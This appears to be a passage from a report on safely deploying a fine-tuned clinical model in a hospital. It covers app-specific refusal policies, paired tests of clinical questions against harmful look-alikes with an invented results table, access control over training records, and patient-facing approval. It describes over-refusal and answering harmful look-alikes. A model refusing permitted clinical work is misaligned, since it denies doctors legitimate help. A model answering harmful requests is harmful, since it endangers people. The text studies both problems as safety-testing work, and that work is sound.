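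*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) argues that an application's own policy should decide how it handles sensitive questions, because general safety rules can make models refuse too often. The hospital could write such a policy with its toxicologists, and the provider could give it to the judge model. IBM's Granite Guardian, for example, needs no further training to check for a risk that the user describes.

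A better test would pair each clinical question with a similar one that reveals an intention to cause harm. Thinking Machines Lab used pairs of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes in 17 languages to test Inkling. With 100 invented pairs, the results for two versions of the hospital's model might be:

| | Clinical questions answered | Harmful look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 96 | 2 |
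| Version B | 96 | 40 |

Both versions are equally useful to doctors, but only version A should pass. The provider should also run its ordinary, unmodified tests on weapons, malware and other subjects, because the hospital has no reason to want fewer refusals on those.

Paired questions can't identify someone who hides a harmful purpose, so the hospital also has to control who can log in. If only clinicians use the model, it gives them little information they couldn't already find. Risks remain from a clinician in crisis, a stolen password or a computer left unlocked on a ward. Refusal tests also wouldn't reveal that the model gives the wrong dose of an antidote, which may be the most likely way for it to hurt a patient.

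A model fine-tuned on patient records also needs limits on who can use it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to see every document in its training data, because the model might reveal any of them. If emergency doctors can open 4,000 case notes and pharmacists can open 3,000, but only 1,800 are open to both, a model for both groups should be trained on those 1,800 at most. Training on published treatment guidelines instead would avoid the problem, since both groups can already read them.

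The hospital might later want to put the same model on its website for patients. The model would then answer anonymous people, some of them in danger, and its earlier test results would no longer apply. Under a rule like Anthropic's for security firms, the hospital would need separate approval for the website, and the provider could refuse it while still letting the doctors use the model.
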